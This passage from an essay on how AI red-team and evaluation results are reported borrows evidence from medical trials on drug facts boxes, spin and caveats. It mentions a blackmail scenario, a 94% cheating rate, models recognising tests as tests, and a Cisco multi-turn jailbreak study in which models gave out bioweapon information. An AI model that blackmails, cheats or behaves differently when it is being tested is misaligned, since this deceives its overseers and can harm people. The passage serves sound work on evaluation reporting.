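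Publishing test material can also spoil a test, because later models may learn from it. This may have happened with the blackmail scenario. Reed and colleagues answer that a single sample question carries much less risk than a whole test. The Canadian guidance recommends keeping part of a test secret. If a model does much better on the public part than on a secret part of similar difficulty, it has probably seen the public questions. The secret part has to be large, because developers can use the public questions to generate many similar ones for training.

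Government bodies could hold such material. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST has begun a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that process images as well as text. Readers can't inspect a secret test, so they have to rely on whoever keeps it. Testers could reduce this reliance by publishing each scenario in full once they stop using it.

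Developers may also object that fuller reports take too much time. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that companies write system cards on "aggressive commercial schedules", and designed STREAM to add little work beyond that of a rigorous test. A few sentences are enough for many of the criteria, and a three-page template is available.

This is a good answer for facts that testers already have, such as the model version or the number of runs. Other information takes more work and money, because someone has to recruit experts for a human baseline and pay people to check an AI judge's verdicts. STREAM allows for this by giving full credit to a report that explains why the testers ran no ablations. The number of discarded scenarios is easy to record during testing but may be impossible to reconstruct afterwards, so developers need to know the reporting requirements before they start.

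A company could also complete a checklist without giving readers useful information. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions with specific ones. Instead of asking how a test was developed, for instance, they ask what experience its question-writers had and whether anyone independent reviewed its answers. According to the Canadian guidance, overly rigid rules can encourage people to game them. Medicine's experience with CONSORT suggests that better wording won't be enough unless outsiders also check the reports.

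Checklists are therefore most useful when they require material that someone else can check. The EU Code's random samples are a good example, because a company can't improve them by careful phrasing. Suppose a model identified the exercise as a test in 30% of runs and the company's report left this out. Five random transcripts would have an 83% chance of including at least one such run. If the model did so in only 5% of runs, the chance would fall to 23%, and the AI Office would need 59 transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

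## Does supplying the context change what readers conclude?

Fuller reports are worth the effort only if they change what readers conclude. Medical researchers have tested this by randomly assigning people to read different versions of the same information and comparing their answers. People who get the missing facts usually answer much more accurately, though many still make mistakes.

### The drug facts box

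Many American drug advertisements tell people what a drug treats but give no data on how well it works. Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, physicians at Dartmouth College, designed a one-page summary called the drug facts box to fill that gap. It is mainly a table showing how often each benefit and side effect occurred in people who took the drug and in people who didn't.

In one trial, 231 people saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs, one of which worked much better than the other. The drugs' names were invented, but the data were real. Wiencke reports in *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"* that 70% of the people who also saw facts boxes recognised the better drug as "a lot more effective", compared with 8% of those who saw the standard small print. Schwartz and Woloshin (2013), in *The Drug Facts Box*, add that 68% of the people who saw the boxes chose that drug, compared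 with 31% of those who saw the small print. In a companion trial on heart drugs, 72% of people with the box correctly identified how much a statin reduced heart attack risk, compared with 9% of people without it. Of those without the box, 65% overestimated the benefit at least tenfold.

The gaps are this large mainly because the comparison groups had no figures to work from. Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020) tested layout alone in *Risk communication in tables versus text*. They gave 2,305 UK residents the same facts about flu vaccines or about antibiotics for ear infections, either as a table or as text. People with the table answered 79.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 69.7% for people with the text. Other evidence on layout is mixed. The review *Effect of different visual presentations on the comprehension of prognostic information* covers three comparisons of tables with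 text, of which two found no significant difference and one found scores of 85% for the table and 72% for the text.

Printing the missing figures probably matters more than putting them in a table. Schwartz and Woloshin declared a conflict of interest because they co-founded a start-up, Informulary, so it helps that other researchers also found a benefit. That benefit had nearly gone six weeks later, when Brick and colleagues asked the same questions without showing the information again and scores were 29.8% for the table and 27.7% for the text.

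### Readers need the comparison figure

Drug leaflets in the European Union list how often people taking a drug experience each side effect, but not how often the same symptoms occur without it. In *Alternative package leaflets improve people’s understanding of drug side effects*, Mühlbauer, Prinz and colleagues (2018) randomly gave 397 laypeople one of four leaflets for an invented drug. The standard leaflet listed high blood sugar as affecting more than 1 in 10 users. The three alternatives reported 16 cases per 100 people with the drug and 13 per 100 without it, and added that the drug caused 3 extra cases.

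The researchers then asked how many cases the drug caused. For the two side effects that were more common with the drug, 2% to 3% of people with the standard leaflet answered correctly, compared with 55% to 82% of people with the alternatives. Readers of the standard leaflet had no way to work out the answer. Up to 45% of people with the alternatives got it wrong even though the answer was on the page, which is more worrying. Depression was less common with the drug (9 cases per 100 people against 12), but at most 43% of readers recognised that the drug had caused none of the cases.

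More explanation didn't always help. When asked how many users would experience each side effect, 68% to 76% of people with a plain facts box answered correctly, compared with 53% to 56% of people whose box also had reading instructions. The study was exploratory and needs repeating, but the result is a reason to keep such boxes short.

Professional training doesn't guarantee a correct reading either. In an earlier survey by some of the same researchers, over 80% of health professionals wrongly assumed that the drug caused the side effects at the listed rates. Adding figures for a placebo group improved their answers only slightly.

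An AI report that gives a rate from an experiment should therefore print the control rate beside it and state the difference. Without the 4% control rate, the 94% cheating rate from Vaid's experiments can lead readers to make the same mistake as they did with the drug leaflet.

### Percentages or counts

Natural frequencies express a risk as a count, such as "3 in 1,000", instead of 0.3%. Specialists in explaining risk often recommend them because counts are easier to picture. But in a national trial with 2,944 people, Schwartz and Woloshin found that percentages alone worked as well as percentages and frequencies together, and sometimes better. Schwartz and Woloshin now use percentages alone.

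Counts can also mislead readers about how many people were studied. In the trial by Brick and colleagues, about 8% of the people who left comments thought "out of 100" or "out of 1,000" was the number of patients studied, and many of them complained that it was too small. The figures came from reviews of much larger groups.

AI reports are especially likely to cause this confusion because they use both kinds of number. "96 of 100 runs" describes a sample, while "3 in 1,000 conversations" may be an estimate from a million conversations. A report can avoid this by giving the percentage with the actual count, as in "96% (96 of 100 runs)".

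### Spin in abstracts, press releases and news

Wording affects readers too. Medical researchers use "spin" for presentation that, deliberately or not, makes a treatment seem more effective or safer than the results show. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019) took 30 real news stories about drug research and rewrote each without spin. They randomly assigned 900 members of an online patient community to read an original or a rewritten story, and asked how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely).

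| Research in the story | Average rating with spin | Average rating without spin |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal studies | 7.5 | 5.8 |
| Early trials without random assignment | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| Later randomised trials | 7.2 | 4.9 |

These differences may be larger than everyday news would produce, because the researchers picked the story with the most spin when several covered the same study. Only about 1% of the people they invited took part. They also added caveats to the rewritten stories, so the trials can't separate the effect of those caveats from the effect of removing spin.

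Experts seem less easily swayed. The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* describes an earlier trial in which 300 clinicians read summaries of cancer trials that had found no significant benefit on their main outcome. According to the review *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, spin raised the clinicians' rating of the treatment by 0.71 points (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35), so the effect on experts could be very small. The same review found that only two of 35 reports on spin had examined its effect on readers.

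Journalists often repeat spin that began with researchers. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* followed 41 trials from the scientific article to the news. Of the 17 articles with spin in the abstract, 16 led to press releases and news items with the same spin. Of the 24 articles without it, only three had press releases that added spin, and the news repeated it each time. The sample is small, but Boutron and colleagues cite an analysis of 534 press releases that also found that most of the spin began before the news story, in that case in the press release.

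If AI news works the same way, developers can prevent many misleading headlines by improving their own summaries. For example, if Anthropic's blackmail study had opened with a chart of all 16 models instead of five, Nolan might not have misreported the lowest rate.

### Do caveats make readers dismiss real warnings?

People who publish warnings about AI have reason to worry that readers who learn a scenario was contrived may decide there is nothing to fix. The medical trials offer only indirect evidence on this, because most of them concern a treatment's benefits. A caveat about benefits can make patients more careful about a drug, but a caveat about an AI system's risks could make the public less careful.

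In the news trials, at least, caveats didn't lead readers to dismiss the findings. The rewritten stories about laboratory and animal studies included a standard caution that fewer than 1% of such drugs win approval, yet readers still gave those treatments an average of 5.8 out of 10. The scale wasn't a literal probability, but if anything the cautions had too little effect.

Specific caveats can also improve decisions. In another trial with 2,944 people, Schwartz and Woloshin added brief explanations of what was still uncertain about a drug. One explanation covered surrogate outcomes, measurements such as cholesterol that stand in for what patients care about, such as heart attacks. With this explanation, 71% of people chose a drug shown to reduce heart attacks over one shown only to lower cholesterol, compared with 59% without it. Another explanation, about the unknown safety of new drugs,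 raised the share who chose an equally effective older drug from 34% to 53%. An attack success rate is often a surrogate outcome too, since it counts forbidden answers rather than harm.

None of these trials directly measured whether admitting uncertainty reduces readers' trust in a source. Brick and colleagues found the same moderate level of trust, about 3.6 out of 5, in people who read the table and people who read the text, but both groups had the same information. The clinicians in the cancer study rated trials as less rigorous when the abstract contained spin, even though they rated the treatment more highly. This suggests that overstating a result can somewhat reduce a study's credibility with experts, but it is weak evidence about the public.

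Until someone tests how caveats on AI warnings change what readers conclude, the safest approach is to state which conclusion a caveat limits and which it doesn't affect. The UK AI Security Institute did this in its report on the July 2026 incident, stating that the behaviour was possible but leaving open how likely it was. Writing only "The scenario was artificial" would leave readers to guess how much of the finding still holds.

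### What AI researchers know about their readers

The medical trials measured what people understood. Reuel and colleagues, whose software audited about 102,000 published AI scores, instead interviewed 12 people between February and April 2026, including engineers, evaluators and policy specialists. All the policy specialists said that people in their field need clear takeaways because they have little time to piece together technical details.

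The software therefore opens in a summary mode for non-technical readers. The technical view lists missing settings, while the summary describes them in sentences such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Each benchmark has notes on what it measures, its main caveat and who it is for.

The people interviewed generally liked the software, and one said it saved a great deal of time. But the researchers had not yet tested its usability systematically, and people can like a format without understanding it. In the trial by Brick and colleagues, people felt about equally well informed after reading the table or the text, although their scores differed by ten percentage points. Interviews alone could have missed that difference. The interviews about the software were also about benchmark results in general, so they don't show how well anyone understands a red-team finding.

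### A fact box for an adversarial evaluation

A fact box for a red-team result could have seven fields: the type of claim, the scenario, the effort, the count and its denominator, the control or base rate, the differences from the product, and what would change the conclusion. The example here is *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a test by the networking company Cisco of 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. It compared attacks that use one prompt with "multi-turn" attacks, in which the attacker adapts over several messages. The last column marks what the report omits.

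| Field | Cisco's multi-turn test, May 2026 | Left blank |
|---|---|---|
| Type of claim | Existence proof: every model failed some attacks. Comparison: models rank differently in single-prompt and multi-turn tests | |
| Scenario | Conversations in which an attacker seeks forbidden output, some on deliberately difficult topics | |
| Effort | 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations | Who or what attacked, the limit on messages, time, cost and stopping rule |
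| Count and denominator | Successful attacks as a share of all attacks on each model: 7.9% to 88.3% | How often the judge was wrong |
| Control or base rate | A separate test with 2,006 single prompts per model: 2.2% to 64.9% | How often such attacks occur in real use |
| Differences from the product | Models without the system prompts, content filters and other controls of a finished product | Success rates with those controls |
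| What would change the conclusion | New runs, more attacks or model updates could change the ranking | Any result named in advance that would count against the claim |

Some of the missing details matter more than others. Conley and Chang say that the verdicts came with the data and that the mix of human and automated judging was outside their report's scope. Without the judge's error rates, the low percentages are hard to interpret, because false alarms could account for much of a rate near 8%. The missing base rate matters less for their claims, since they warn against using the results to estimate how common such failures are in the real world.

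The single-prompt test is also a weaker control than it looks. GPT-5.4 failed 2.7% of single prompts and 24.7% of multi-turn attacks, which Conley and Chang describe as a ninefold increase. But the failure rate of Amazon's Nova 2 Lite fell from 34.1% to 7.9%. Such a large drop would be very unlikely if the multi-turn attacker had started with the same prompts and kept going after each refusal. The two tests must therefore differ in more than the number of messages, perhaps in their requests or in how they count successes. The results show that a model's score on one test poorly predicts its score on the other, but they don't show how much the extra messages contributed.

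On average, each model faced about 466 attacks in 97 conversations. A rate of 12% would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points if all the attacks were independent, and about 6.5 points if attacks in the same conversation always had the same outcome. Either way, the six models that scored between 11% and 14% are too close to rank, but the gap between them and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at 73.4%, is far too large to be due to chance.

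The highest rate in the range, 88.3%, was for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off. With reasoning on, the rate was 43.5%. Cisco counted the two versions as separate models.

A reader should also know who ran the test. Cisco sells AI security products, and its summary presents the findings as useful for one of them. Cisco concludes that companies need protection outside the model, such as guardrails and monitoring. This is reasonable, but Cisco also stands to benefit because it sells such protection.

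Even the box's first few fields would have helped readers interpret one headline. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* continued with "Attack success rates hit 88%." The article began by reporting that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini had given Cisco's researchers information about biological weapons. But the 88% was the attack success rate for Grok across all the topics in the test. The biological finding, which The Next Web took from the Wall Street Journal, doesn't need a percentage because it is an existence proof.

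A randomised trial could test whether such a box works by giving people two news stories, each with or without the box. One story would report a high failure rate from a contrived test that is weak evidence about ordinary use, and the other a single failure serious enough to need fixing. Readers would answer factual questions, including some where the right answer is "can't tell from this test", and would say what they think the developer should do. A good box would reduce unwarranted alarm about the first result without making readers less likely to call for action on the second. If it made them less concerned about both, the worry about caveats would be justified.
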